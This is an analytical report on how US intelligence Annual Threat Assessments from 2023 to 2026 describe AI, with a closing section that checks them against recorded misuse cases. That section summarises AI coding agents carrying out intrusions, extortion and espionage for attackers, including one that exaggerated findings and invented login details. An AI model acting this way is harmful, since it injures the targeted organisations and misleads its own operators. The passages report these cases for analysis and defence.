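# AI in the US Intelligence Community's Annual Threat Assessments, 2023 to 2025

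## What the Annual Threat Assessment is and how to read its judgements

The Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community (the assessment) is an unclassified report on threats to the United States that the Director of National Intelligence gives to Congress each year. It contains the agreed views of the intelligence community, the group of US government intelligence agencies that includes the CIA, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the intelligence arm of the FBI. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the agencies, publishes it. Most of each edition concerns hostile states, terrorism and crime. Artificial intelligence takes up a small part, mainly in passages on China's technology, influence operations and new technologies in general. These passages are among the few statements on AI that the agencies agree on and publish every year,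 and their wording and placement changed between 2023 and 2025. Reading them takes some care because words such as "almost certainly" have set numerical meanings in US intelligence writing, and because each edition uses only information available by a fixed cutoff date.

### Who writes it, and under what law

The National Intelligence Council, a group of senior analysts within ODNI called National Intelligence Officers, drafts the assessment. The foreword to ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2024) describes these officers as working closely with analysts across the agencies. The foreword to the 2025 edition adds the wider government and foreign and outside experts, and calls the result an "official, coordinated evaluation". Coordination means that agencies with different evidence and habits could all accept each sentence, so the wording is probably often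 a compromise between them.

Congress made the report compulsory in December 2020, through Section 617 of the Intelligence Authorization Act for fiscal year 2021. The provision, now 50 U.S.C. § 3043b, requires the Director to submit an assessment of worldwide threats to the intelligence and armed services committees of both houses by the first Monday in February each year. The Director must prepare it in coordination with the heads of the agencies. The report itself must be unclassified, and the Director may attach a classified annex only to protect intelligence sources and methods. If the committees ask, the Director must also testify about the report in open session. A closed hearing can follow immediately for testimony that would expose those sources.

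The hearings predate the law. CNN (2020) reported that in January 2020 the agencies were pressing to avoid the public hearing, though officials still expected to publish the written report. Senior leaders did not testify in public that year, and the broadcaster KION attributes the new legal requirement to their failure to do so. KLCC's *Intelligence Chiefs Say China, Russia Are Biggest Threats To U.S* (2021) describes the next formal presentation, in April 2021, as the first in two years.

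The session of 8 March 2023 was typical. The Senate Intelligence Committee published the transcript as *Open Hearing* (2024). Avril Haines, then Director of National Intelligence, delivered one statement on behalf of herself and the heads of the CIA, the FBI, the NSA and the Defense Intelligence Agency, who appeared with her. The chairman, Mark Warner, announced that a closed session would follow immediately. That May, Haines testified again on worldwide threats, this time to the Senate Armed Services Committee.

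These hearings are the main chance for anyone outside the agencies to press them publicly about the text, but members do not always use them for that. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank, reported in *What Happened at the Trump Administration's Annual Threat Assessment Hearing?* that every Democrat at the 2025 Senate hearing spent almost all of their allotted time on a leaked group chat about military strikes in Yemen. The witnesses mentioned China's progress in AI, but the chat largely overshadowed that year's hearings.

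### Three editions and their dates

At the front of each edition, ODNI prints a date and an information cut-off, after which the drafters used no new information. The 2023 dates below come from ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2023), and those for later years come from the two editions already named. The release dates for 2023 and 2024 come from ODNI's news releases, ODNI (2023) and ODNI (2024), and the 2025 release date comes from HSToday's *ODNI's 2025 Annual Threat Assessment Warns of Intensifying Global Challenges from China* (2025).

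| Edition | Date on the cover | Information cut-off | Public release | Director |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 6 February 2023 | 18 January 2023 | 8 March 2023 | Avril Haines |
| 2024 | 5 February 2024 | 22 January 2024 | 11 March 2024 | Avril Haines |
| 2025 | March 2025 | 18 March 2025 | 25 March 2025 | Tulsi Gabbard |

The 2023 and 2024 editions are dated the first Monday in February, the statutory deadline. ODNI released them to the public about a month later, on the day of the Senate hearing, when the information was seven weeks old. ODNI missed the deadline in 2025, but the information cut-off for that edition was only a week before release. The 2025 edition covers fourteen months of events since the previous cut-off, compared with twelve for the 2024 edition. These differences matter when comparing the two editions on a fast-moving subject like AI.

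For AI, the 2023 cut-off matters most. OpenAI released ChatGPT, the chatbot that brought large language models (AI systems trained on large amounts of text) to a mass audience, on 30 November 2022. The drafters stopped adding information seven weeks later. The assessment takes months to compile, according to CSIS, so the drafters may have written much of the 2023 text before ChatGPT's release. Readers therefore cannot treat any omissions about chatbots in that edition as a judgement that chatbots posed no threat.

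The assessment also has a stated time horizon. The 2023 edition focuses on the most direct and serious threats "during the next year". The 2024 and 2025 editions change this to "primarily during the next year", which leaves a little more room for longer views. A statement about 2030 falls well outside that period, so readers may want to check whether it is a forecast or a description of something that already exists.

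### What the probability words mean

US intelligence analysts use estimative language, a fixed vocabulary in which each expression stands for a range of probability. The rules are in Intelligence Community Directive 203, published as ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015). When analysts express a likelihood, the directive obliges them to choose from one of two sets of terms:

| First set | Second set | Probability |
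|---|---|---|
| almost no chance | remote | 1–5% |
| very unlikely | highly improbable | 5–20% |
| unlikely | improbable | 20–45% |
| roughly even chance | roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| likely | probable, probably | 55–80% |
| very likely | highly probable | 80–95% |
| almost certain, almost certainly | nearly certain | 95–99% |

Some of these meanings differ from everyday English. "Unlikely" can describe an event with a chance of more than two in five. "Likely" and "probably" mean the same thing, and the Annual Threat Assessment mixes them, although the directive strongly discourages mixing the two sets of terms. In the 2025 edition, China "will likely" apply stronger pressure to Taiwan and "probably will" increase economic coercion if Taiwan moves towards formal independence.

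Many sentences in the assessments can't be placed on the scale. The words "may" and "could" have no probability range, and neither do flat statements with "is" or "will". In the 2023 edition, for example, the agencies write that China's AI and data analytics capabilities "could expand beyond domestic use", without indicating how likely that is.

The directive separates the likelihood of an event from analytic confidence, which depends on the quantity and quality of the source material, how sound the logic is, and how well the analysts understand the topic. A person who has tossed a coin a thousand times can give even odds on the next toss with high confidence, but might give even odds on an election in an unfamiliar country with very little confidence. To keep the two apart, ODNI forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence.

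Agencies can agree on a probability but differ in how confident they are in it. The 2024 edition has an example unrelated to AI, the unexplained symptoms that US personnel first reported in Cuba in 2016. Most agencies concluded that it was "very unlikely" (5–20 percent) that a foreign adversary was responsible. The edition states separately that the agencies' confidence varied, because gaps remained in what they could collect on foreign adversaries.

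The system works only if readers know the scale, and most do not. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, showed 924 members of the public sentences from US intelligence reports and asked what range of probability the writers had in mind. They measured how much each answer overlapped with the official range. For example, a reader who took "very unlikely" to mean 1–15 percent, when the official range is 5–20 percent, scored 53 percent, because the two ranges share ten of the nineteen points they span together. Readers who saw only the words averaged 32 percent, while those who also saw the numbers in brackets after the words averaged 66 percent. A link to the full table, or a pop-up, helped far less.

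Only 3 percent of the experiment's participants were in the United States, and the sentences tested only four of the seven expressions, leaving out "almost certainly". The scoring was also strict, as readers lost marks even when they gave a narrow range inside the official one. *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes*, a re-analysis, used a more lenient measure for that reason, but it did not call the original method wrong. Given the strict scoring, the 32 percent figure probably understates how well people do. But the assessments print the words without the numbers, and readers did worst when the numbers were missing.

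### A worked reading of "almost certainly"

According to the 2025 edition, China "almost certainly has" a many-sided national strategy "designed to displace the United States" as the most influential power in AI by 2030. "Almost certainly" is the strongest probability term in the edition's passage on AI.

On the directive's scale, "almost certainly" means 95 to 99 percent. The adverb modifies "has", whose object is a strategy, and everything after "designed to", including the date, describes the strategy's purpose. The agencies are therefore assigning that probability to the existence of the strategy in the form described. They give no probability that the strategy will work.

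A little notation shows how far apart the two claims are. Let S stand for "China has this strategy" and D for "China displaces the United States by 2030". The probability of D is then

P(D) = P(D given S) × P(S) + P(D given not-S) × P(not-S).

The agencies' sentence gives a range only for P(S). If P(S) is 0.97, the middle of that range, the second term can add at most 0.03, so P(D) depends almost entirely on P(D given S), the chance of success for a country that has the strategy. Two people can accept the sentence in full and reach very different values of P(D). For illustration, someone who puts the chance of success at one in ten gets about 10 percent, and someone who puts it at six in ten gets about 58 percent.

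The assessments do attach probabilities to outcomes in other judgements. The 2023 edition says that China "probably will achieve world-class status" in nearly every area of space technology by 2030. "Probably" applies to "will achieve", so the sentence forecasts success with a probability of 55 to 80 percent. The AI sentence also gives 2030 as its date, but it is not a forecast of this kind because it does not say "China almost certainly will displace".

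The 2025 edition makes a similar judgement in the same paragraph, that China's armed forces "probably" plan to use large language models for deception, among other things. "Probably" here means a 55 to 80 percent chance that they have such a plan. The edition again does not specify how often or how well they will carry it out.

Press summaries tend to drop the qualifier. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn, in *China poses top military, cyber threat to US, says intel chiefs* (2025), reported China as "seeking to displace the US as the top AI power by 2030". "Seeking" correctly presents this as an aim, but Dawn left out "almost certainly", so the agencies' estimate reads as fact. The omission matters little here because "almost certainly" means a likelihood of 95 percent or more. Dropping "probably" would mislead readers much more, since the agencies use that word for judgements with up to a 45 percent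 chance of being wrong.

### What an unclassified assessment leaves out

The AI sentence gives no confidence level and does not describe its sources. Analysts probably could not reach 95 percent on evidence they thought poor, so the word implies a fairly solid basis. The public cannot tell whether that basis is intercepted communications, human sources or a reading of published Chinese plans. Under Directive 203, analysts are to describe the quality of their sources, but they may apply the standards in a manner suited to each product. The National Intelligence Council offers policymakers further information only "in a classified setting".

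The assessments also omit most disagreement between agencies, though the practice is uneven. The 2024 edition reports that the National Intelligence Council and four agencies thought COVID-19 more likely came from natural exposure to an infected animal, the Department of Energy and the FBI favoured a laboratory incident, and the CIA and one other agency could not decide. The 2025 edition gives the CIA's new view, that a research-related origin is more likely, but does not say where the others stand. Under the directive, analysts should bring significant differences to their customers' attention, so dissent can appear in an unclassified text. The sentence on China's AI strategy has no such breakdown. Every agency may have put its likelihood at 95 percent or more, or one or two may have preferred "very likely" and given way.

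The lack of criteria is a more serious gap for anyone who wants to check the agencies' record. The directive recommends naming indicators that would change a judgement if analysts detected them. The AI paragraph doesn't explain whether "most influential AI power" means having the best models, the most users abroad, the largest market share or the most influence over rules. Observers in 2030 could therefore agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether China had achieved that status.

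In 2023, the agencies predicted that China would probably reach "world-class status" in most space technologies by 2030. In the 2025 edition, they wrote that it had already done so. The forecast appears either to have been fulfilled five years early or to have been much too cautious. The 2025 passage doesn't define "world-class" or mention the earlier date. Under Directive 203, writers of recurrent reports are supposed to note any changes in their judgements, but here readers have to compare the editions to notice the change.

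Choosing which subjects to include, and in what order, is different from judging probability, and no scale governs the choice. The 2025 edition dropped climate change. When Senator Angus King asked who had decided that, Gabbard answered, according to CSIS, that the assessment concentrated on the threats "we deem most critical", but she did not claim that the agencies had found the danger smaller.

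The introductions to the 2023 and 2024 editions include a warning that the order of topics "does not necessarily indicate their relative importance" in the agencies' view, which limits what readers can infer from where AI appears. ODNI reordered the 2025 edition and omitted the warning. The foreword's only explanation of the new order is that threats are arranged by actor, with nonstate groups first and then the major states. The edition opens with foreign drug traffickers, whom the witnesses that year named as the top threat. ODNI does not say whether the order of later topics, including AI, also reflects their importance.

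## How the treatment of AI changed from edition to edition

In 2023 the agencies mentioned AI in two sentences. In 2024 they treated it as a danger in its own right, and in 2025 they wrote about it only as something that China and Russia develop and use. The March 2026 edition has a chapter on AI. The table counts every use of "AI" in the four texts, including compounds such as "AI-generated" but not headings or contents pages. A dash means the edition has no such section.

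| Where "AI" appears | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreword | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Technology in general | 1 | 10 | – | 18 |
| Digital repression | 0 | 1 | – | – |
| China | 1 | 7 | 10 | 1 |
| Russia | 0 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Warfare in general | – | – | – | 1 |
| Total | 2 | 21 | 15 | 21 |

The 2025 edition mentions AI fewer times than the 2024 edition, but it is also shorter, at 31 pages rather than 40. Both mention AI about once every two pages, though in different places.

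### From two sentences to a section, and back to two countries

Two sentences in ODNI's 2023 edition mention AI. One is about China's AI and data analytics. The other opens a section called "Developments in Technology" and gives AI and biotechnology as its two examples of fast-moving fields. Most of that section covers other topics, such as genetic databases and supercomputers. Machine learning appears in one bullet point, on how its convergence with high-performance computing and big data "could have broad yet unidentified consequences". The foreword refers to "rapidly emerging or evolving technologies" without naming any.

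The 2023 assessment does not mention generative AI, large language models or deepfakes. ChatGPT was only seven weeks old at the information cut-off, which makes the omission less surprising. The closest passage is about the analysis of huge quantities of data, which the agencies thought might help adversaries to "shape political discourse through disinformation operations".

In the 2024 edition, ODNI named generative AI five times. In the foreword, it singled out AI and biotechnology as rapidly advancing and forecast that convergence between scientific fields "probably will result in further significant breakthroughs". Nearly half of the mentions of AI are in the section "Disruptive Technology", which opens the part on transnational issues. There ODNI wrote that recent advances were "moving AI into its industrial age", an undefined phrase that seems to mean AI is passing from research into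 mass use across the economy. It expected "potentially huge economic impacts" and a range of unintended consequences, from deepfakes and misinformation to AI-generated computer viruses and new chemical weapons. It did not give a probability for any of these consequences.

The 2025 assessment drops the general section and leaves AI out of the foreword. Ten of its fifteen mentions of AI are in the chapter on China, and the other five are in the chapter on Russia.

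### The sentence about norms

In 2023 the agencies wrote that new technologies, particularly AI and biotechnology, were spreading faster than companies and governments could "shape norms, protect privacy, and prevent dangerous outcomes". The 2024 assessment kept the first half of that sentence almost word for word but changed the second half to say that the pace of development "makes it challenging" to shape norms on civil liberties, privacy and ethics.

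The later version is weaker. The 2023 edition described governments as falling behind, whereas the later one calls their task "challenging", which implies that it may still be possible. The later sentence also omits "dangerous outcomes", although the same section goes on to list viruses and chemical weapons. The edit may simply have replaced a vague phrase with examples, and new chemical weapons are hardly milder than "dangerous outcomes", so it probably does not mean that the agencies had become less worried.

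The 2025 edition dropped the sentence without replacing it. The 2026 edition has a loosely similar one, in which ODNI wrote that AI and quantum technologies bring new risks that need "serious analysis and mitigation from the outset". This is advice about handling risk and doesn't claim that governments are falling behind. The 2026 edition also doesn't return to privacy, civil liberties or ethics.

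### Chemical weapons and biotechnology

Only the 2024 edition connects AI with chemical weapons, and only in that one list. Its separate passage on chemical weapons discusses states using them against dissidents, defectors and protesters, and does not mention AI. Different people may have drafted the two passages.

The 2024 Annual Threat Assessment gave more space to AI for drug discovery. A new drug usually takes more than ten years and billions of dollars to develop. Machine-learning models can predict how a candidate drug will behave in the body, so chemists spend less laboratory time on compounds that fail. Chinese researchers had called this use of generative AI "revolutionary". The assessment did not connect it to its warning about chemical weapons, although both involve using a model to search for molecules with a particular effect on the body.

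The 2023, 2024 and 2026 Annual Threat Assessments list the same worrying technologies when discussing biological weapons: bioinformatics, synthetic biology, nanotechnology and genomic editing. AI is not on the list in any of the three editions.

The 2023 and 2024 assessments usually discussed AI alongside biotechnology. The 2025 assessment had a separate paragraph on biotechnology in its China section, covering genetic data and Beijing's goal of growing its domestic bioeconomy to $3.3 trillion that year. The 2026 assessment paired AI with quantum computing instead and mentioned biotechnology only as a possible source of biological threats.

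### Digital repression

The 2023 edition has about a page on governments that use technology to control people, at home and abroad. ODNI judged that over the next several years governments were likely to learn quickly how to exploit more intrusive technologies, "particularly automated surveillance and identity resolution techniques". Identity resolution means matching scattered records to one person. AI does much of this work, but the passage does not use the term "AI". ODNI valued the commercial spyware industry at $12 billion.

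The 2024 assessment lists generative AI among the technologies that governments are likely to use for transnational repression, the harassment of critics and emigrants in other countries. It does not explain how generative AI would help, but it does report that at least 74 countries contracted with private companies for spyware between 2011 and 2023.

The assessments also became more definite about China's use of AI in spying. The 2023 assessment said that China's AI and data analytics "could expand beyond domestic use". The 2024 assessment stated as fact that China was rapidly improving them "for intelligence operations".

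The 2025 edition no longer has a section on digital repression, and it omits the sentence, present in 2023 and 2024, that China leads the world in surveillance and censorship. It still includes "mass surveillance" in a list of things for which China wants AI, and a statement that Chinese firms lead the world in the technology for it. The 2026 edition contains neither the list item nor the statement.

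### Military AI

The assessments become steadily more concrete about military uses of AI. The 2023 assessment does not mention AI in its passages on China's and Russia's armed forces. The 2024 assessment says the PLA was "researching" AI to help guide missiles, detect and identify targets, and support autonomous systems. It also says the PLA was fielding technologies to process information at "machine speed" so that commanders could plan and decide faster.

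By 2025 the agencies were reporting that Russia was using AI in war. ODNI wrote that Moscow was deploying "nascent AI applications on and off the battlefield" and had demonstrated AI-enabled equipment against drones in Ukraine. The agencies added that this experience probably would sharpen Russian tactics in a future conflict with the United States or NATO. The 2025 text no longer mentions the PLA's work on missile guidance and target detection, though it still lists Chinese "intelligent weapons" without details.

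ODNI's 2026 assessment named no country. It said AI "has already been employed in recent conflicts" to influence targeting and speed up decisions, and called this a significant shift in the nature of modern warfare. Three pages later, its chapter on military threats said that "the fundamental principles of warfare are unchanged". Both statements can be true, since methods may change while principles do not, but the assessment did not reconcile them. The military chapter was more specific, saying that uncrewed systems, combined with commercial satellite imagery and AI, will put real-time surveillance and targeting within reach of many militaries.

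The 2024 text is about Chinese research, the 2025 text about Russian practice and the 2026 text about war in general, so these passages are not the history of one programme. But across them, the agencies moved from describing what an adversary was studying to describing what armies had already done.

### Why the 2025 edition changed

One explanation is that the 2025 edition is arranged by actor, so each threat has to be attributed to one. The changes to the 2024 text fit this well. The sentence on Chinese AI for smart cities, mass surveillance, healthcare and weapons moved from "Disruptive Technology" to the China chapter with few changes, as did the one on Chinese firms' lead in image and voice recognition. The sentence on Russian deepfakes moved to the Russia chapter. The 2025 edition dropped the lines about an industrial age, computer viruses, chemical weapons and norms, which named no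 country.

But the 2025 edition also dropped some passages about specific countries. In 2024 ODNI had attributed missile-guidance research to the PLA and AI-assisted spying to China's intelligence services, and had called China "probably" the top perpetrator of physical transnational repression. All of this would have fitted in a chapter on China. The format, which was itself a choice, also left room to mention AI in the foreword, which surveyed threats of every kind.

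The law firm Steptoe, in *US Intelligence's 2025 Worldwide Threat Assessment* (2025), described the 2025 edition as "narrower in scope" and noted that it put transnational criminals at the top. The firm treated the text as a guide to how the government saw threats and where it would direct intelligence collection, to be read alongside President Trump's executive orders. In her opening statement to the Senate, published by ODNI, Gabbard presented the testimony as the collective assessment of 18 intelligence organisations. These accounts are compatible, because the agencies can agree on every sentence of a text while the Director or the White House influences which subjects it covers.

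Events explain what the 2025 assessment added about AI much better than what it removed. It described a "boom in generative AI" in China, where developers had released a large number of models. But it also dropped material on deepfakes and AI-written viruses, and it is hard to think of anything in the fourteen months between the 2024 and 2025 information cut-offs that made either less of a concern.

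The 2026 edition provides a partial test because the Director and the administration were the same as in 2025. ODNI organised it by threat and by region, returned AI to the foreword and gave it a chapter. The administration evidently had no objection to AI as a general subject, so the arrangement by actor probably explains most of AI's absence in 2025. Priorities better explain the absence of digital repression and civil liberties, which ODNI still left out in 2026 although the new arrangement had room for them. The test is imperfect because AI had also become more prominent since 2025.

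The 2025 structure is defensible. A member of Congress who wanted to know what China was doing with AI had to look in five sections of the 2024 edition, but only two of the 2025 edition. Arranging threats by actor also shows whom the government might sanction, deter or negotiate with. But it leaves no place for dangers that any user could pose or that come from the technology itself. This drawback seems serious for AI, because the same model can serve a government, a criminal or a careless company.

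### What the editions leave out

Several risks that AI researchers discuss are missing from all three editions, including accidents and loss of control, in which an AI system acts in ways that its operators did not intend and cannot stop. ODNI's 2024 edition refers to "unintended consequences", but every example involves a person who makes a deepfake, a virus or a weapon, so the consequences are unintended only by the people who built the AI.

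The editions also omit the theft of model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run a copy of the model without paying to develop it. The closest passage is a bullet point in the 2025 edition, directly below the paragraph on China's AI. In it, ODNI reported that China had stolen hundreds of gigabytes of intellectual property from companies on three continents, and that Chinese entities were involved in as much as 80 percent of US economic espionage cases as of 2021. ODNI did not say whether any of the stolen material concerned AI.

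The omission of model weight theft is harder to explain than the omission of loss of control. Intelligence agencies mostly watch foreigners, and a system that escapes its operators has no foreign sponsor. Stealing weights, however, would be ordinary espionage by a known adversary. The agencies may have covered it in classified form or regarded it as part of intellectual property theft.

AI is also absent from the passages on Iran, North Korea, terrorists and criminals in every edition from 2023 to 2026. In 2025 ODNI wrote that criminals were using "enabling technologies" to expand into new markets, but did not name the technologies. No edition discusses AI in the command of nuclear forces. These omissions don't prove that the agencies thought the risks small, since the assessment is short and concentrates on the coming year. But a reader who relied on it would get the impression that only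 two foreign governments had found a hostile use for AI.

### The 2026 edition

ODNI released the next edition on 18 March 2026 (*DNI Gabbard Releases 2026 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community*, 2026). AI and quantum computing share a part called "Technological Challenges", which comes after threats to the US homeland and before the chapters on military, space and cyber threats. The AI chapter is about a page long. It defines AI, which none of the previous three editions did, as technology that lets machines simulate human learning, comprehension, problem solving, creativity and autonomy.

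Much of the chapter concerns economic and military advantage. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) observed that the agencies increasingly described AI in strategic as well as technical terms, and the text supports this. ODNI wrote that leadership in AI gives the United States a "first-mover advantage" which other powers are challenging, and that China is the most capable of them. It also explained that without advanced chips, the largest models could not train on so much data so quickly. For the first time, it described AI as a tool for intelligence work that helps analysts make sense of immense datasets and generate ideas.

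The 2025 Annual Threat Assessment adds a concern with human control, calling it "essential to make sure that humans maintain control of the machines". It lists uses of AI in targeting, weapons design, cyber operations, uncrewed vehicles and intelligence analysis, and says these need careful engineering to reduce the "risk of AI autonomy" before anyone deploys them widely. The danger it describes comes at least partly from the AI systems themselves, rather than only from the people who use them, as in the earlier editions.

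The warning is ambiguous because "AI autonomy" might mean a weapon that picks its own targets as designed, or a system that does something nobody wanted. ODNI gave no likelihood or example and did not say whose systems it meant. The phrase "it is essential" also makes the warning a recommendation, which is unusual in a document meant to estimate threats. Still, nothing else in the four editions comes closer to describing loss of control.

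Outside reaction to the 2026 text was fairly favourable. The National Interest (2026) called it "sharper and more strategically sound" than the intelligence analysis in that year's national security and defence strategies. It approved of the attention to AI but complained that the agencies hedged on specific ongoing cyber operations. Small Wars Journal's *2026 Annual Threat Assessment (ODNI)* (2026) compared the edition with the 2024 one and counted rapid technological change, the major powers and transnational threats among the main pressures described in the 2026 text.

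Defense One pointed out that the 2026 edition skips disinformation. The word appears once, in a list of Russian tools, but the earlier sections on malign influence are gone. The AI chapter says that generative models can produce realistic video and audio but doesn't mention deception. The 2024 and 2025 editions listed theft among Beijing's methods for advancing in technology. The 2026 edition leaves theft out of its account of China's progress and attributes the country's spread of AI to its talent, data, government funding and foreign partnerships.

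AI was therefore absent as a general subject for one year. None of the lost material on repression, norms, computer viruses and chemical weapons returned in 2026. Russia's AI went from five mentions in 2025 to none in 2026, even though the war in which Russia had used it was still going on.

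## AI in influence and cyber operations, checked against recorded cases

The agencies first described how China and Russia might use AI in influence operations, and later how the two countries were already using it. They wrote much less about AI in hacking, and they didn't mention AI in their sections on Iran and North Korea, although technology companies had published cases from both countries by February 2024. The recorded cases support most of what the agencies wrote. They also suggest that foreign propaganda made with AI reached few people in 2024, and that criminals and spies took up AI for hacking faster than a reader of the assessments would have expected.

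### The wording by country and year

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, influence | AI and data analytics "could expand beyond domestic use" | "experimenting with generative AI" | AI-generated news anchors and profile pictures in 2024; the PLA probably plans to use large language models for deception | no mention of AI |
| Russia, influence | no mention of AI | "may use" generative AI; elsewhere, "is using AI to create deepfakes" | "is using AI" for deepfakes | no mention of AI |
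| Iran and North Korea | no mention of AI | no mention of AI | no mention of AI | no mention of AI |
| Cyber operations | no mention of AI | AI-generated computer viruses, as a possible consequence | the PLA's probable plan extends to "attack networks" | AI could "influence offensive and defensive cyber operations" |

The 2023 and 2024 entries for China concern different uses of AI. The 2023 line is about data analytics, which sort and search information. A government could use them to choose targets, but they do not write posts or make videos. ODNI still put the line in its passage on Chinese malign influence. In 2024 it moved the line to a passage on spying, and wrote under influence that China was showing "a higher degree of sophistication". The example that follows, TikTok accounts that targeted US candidates in 2022, does not mention AI. The 2025 edition gave the first concrete example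 of Chinese AI propaganda, the news anchors and profile pictures.

Much of the apparent change in the assessment of Russia between 2024 and 2025 comes from moving a sentence about deepfakes from the technology section to the Russia chapter. In the 2024 Russia chapter, ODNI wrote that influence actors "may use" generative AI to reach Western audiences. Fourteen pages later, in the technology section, it stated as fact that Russia was making deepfakes and "developing the capability to fool experts". The two statements are compatible because the likely targets in the second are people in war zones and unstable countries. But a reader who compared only the Russia chapters would think that the agencies had discovered Russian deepfakes between the two editions.

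Officials also gave more detail in person than in the written assessments. At the 2024 hearing, according to Defense One, Haines said that Russia was using AI tools in its influence efforts in Ukraine. William Burns, then CIA director, said that threat actors in the Arabian Peninsula had used AI to make videos meant to inspire lone-wolf attacks.

The assessments contain few claims about AI in cyber operations to compare with recorded cases. The cyber subsections of the 2023, 2024 and 2026 editions do not mention AI for any country, including Iran and North Korea. In 2023 ODNI described North Korea's "advanced social engineering techniques", which means tricking people into giving access. A fluent chatbot could clearly help with this, but ODNI did not make the connection. The links between AI and hacking are all in passages on technology. The last item in the passage about the PLA, "attack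 networks", could mean either attacks on computer networks or networks of accounts and machines that carry out attacks.

### China's news anchors and profiles

The research company Graphika described AI-generated news anchors in *Deepfake It Till You Make It* (2023), two years before they appeared in the assessment. Its analysts had found videos from a fictitious outlet called Wolf News in late 2022 and traced them to Spamouflage, a long-running pro-China network of fake accounts. The presenters were commercial avatars that anyone could rent. No video had more than about 300 views. The report came out in February 2023, after the information cut-off for that year's assessment, but ODNI could have used the case in 2024.

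*Same targets, new playbooks* (Microsoft, 2024) describes more ambitious work by the same network. During Taiwan's election of January 2024, the network posted a fake audio recording in which Terry Gou, a businessman who had left the presidential race, seemed to endorse another candidate. YouTube removed the recording before many people heard it. Microsoft said this was the first time it had seen a state-backed actor use AI-made content to try to influence a foreign election, and found little evidence that such material had changed opinions. Lee (2025) cites the Taiwanese election and Spamouflage as signs of growing sophistication. That fairly describes the methods, but the results were still poor.

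OpenAI, which can see what users ask its models to write, found a later operation that was probably Chinese. According to Oxford Analytica's *AI has enhanced China's US disinformation campaigns*, the company reported that the operators had used its models to write short posts in English and Chinese for TikTok, X, Facebook and Reddit. "Main" fake accounts published the posts, and other fake accounts replied to make the conversation look real. Engagement is therefore a doubtful measure, because some of the apparent audience was part of the operation.

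The recorded case closest to the 2023 assessment's line on analytics is a set of leaked documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese AI company. Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) reported that the documents show profiles of at least 117 members of Congress and more than 2,000 other American political figures and thought leaders. Axios could not verify the documents, and GoLaxy denied the claims. Even if genuine, the profiles would show preparation at most. That would support the agencies' claim about what "could" happen, but it wouldn't establish that anyone ran a campaign against the people profiled.

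### The 2024 US election

The 2024 election gave the agencies a chance to test their warnings, and ODNI published a series of updates before the vote. On 23 September, ODNI reported that Russia had produced the most AI content about the election, in text, images, audio and video. Iran had used AI to help write social media posts and fake news articles. China was using AI in wider efforts to shape opinion, but not to affect the result of the presidential race.

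ODNI judged that AI had sped up malign influence operations but had not revolutionised them. For the danger to grow, it said, foreign actors would have to get around the restrictions in commercial tools without detection, build advanced models of their own, and target and spread the output well. Officials judged that foreign actors were behind on all three. According to the agencies, one of the best-known Russian fakes of the campaign, a video in which a woman accused Kamala Harris of a hit-and-run accident, was staged with a real actress.

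ODNI did not publish how many items were made with AI or how many people saw them, and US intelligence agencies do not assess how foreign influence affects American opinion or votes. ODNI's verdict is therefore about how the operations worked and leaves open whether they changed anyone's mind.

Company data also show limited spread. In *AI and Covert Influence Operations* (2024), OpenAI described five operations it had stopped, from Russia, China, Iran and a company in Israel. It rated them on a six-step scale of how far an operation spreads beyond its own accounts, and none scored above two. In August 2024, OpenAI banned a group of ChatGPT accounts belonging to an Iranian operation that wrote articles and comments about the US candidates. Most of the operation's social media posts that OpenAI identified had few or no likes, shares or comments.

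ODNI reported in September 2024 that Iran was using generative AI to try to influence an American election. The 2025 edition, published six months later, did not mention it. That edition is organized by actor and has a chapter on Iran, so its structure does not explain the omission.

### Hacking, espionage and extortion

Microsoft and OpenAI published their first joint findings on state hackers in February 2024. They identified five groups that used OpenAI's models, two from China and one each from Russia, Iran and North Korea, mostly for research, translation, drafting and help with code. The findings came three weeks after the information cut-off for the 2024 edition, which explains why that edition does not mention Iranian or North Korean hackers using AI. The 2025 edition does not mention them either, although the findings were public before it was written.

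Google's *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (2025) had a wider scope. It examined how state-backed groups used Gemini, the company's chatbot, and found users linked to more than 20 countries. Iranian groups were the heaviest users. North Koreans used Gemini to draft cover letters and research jobs, as part of the scheme in which they pose as remote IT workers and send their wages home. Google concluded that the groups were working faster but had not gained new capabilities. ODNI's 2026 edition described the same job scheme without mentioning AI.

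The recorded cases changed during 2025. Anthropic's August threat report described a criminal who had used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them. Beyond giving advice, Claude Code helped to find and enter vulnerable networks, sorted through the stolen files, and worked out how much each victim might pay. The criminal threatened to publish the data, and some demands exceeded $500,000. The report gives the sums demanded, not the sums paid. Anthropic discovered the operation through activity on its own service and banned the accounts.

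Anthropic followed this in November with *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). It had detected the campaign in mid-September and attributed it with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers targeted about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work, with people intervening at a few decision points. Claude exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented login details, so the attackers had to check its results. Some security researchers complained that Anthropic had not published the technical traces others would need to confirm its account.

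In February 2026, Amazon's security team reported that an apparently low-skilled Russian-speaking criminal or small group had used commercial AI services to break into more than 600 firewall devices in over 55 countries within about five weeks. The devices had weak passwords and no second login check. The attacker generally gave up and moved on when defences were better. AI mainly increased the scale of the attack, which is still a serious problem for anyone who has relied on being too minor a target.

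All three cases were public before the 2026 cut-off of 14 March, yet ODNI (2026) wrote only that AI "has the potential" to influence cyber operations. By then, this understated the evidence. Lack of time is not a good explanation, because the same edition covers an attack on a US medical technology company that an Iran-linked group claimed on 11 March. The National Interest complained about hedging, a criticism that fits the treatment of AI, but gave the edition's analysis of the cyber landscape "a strong grade".

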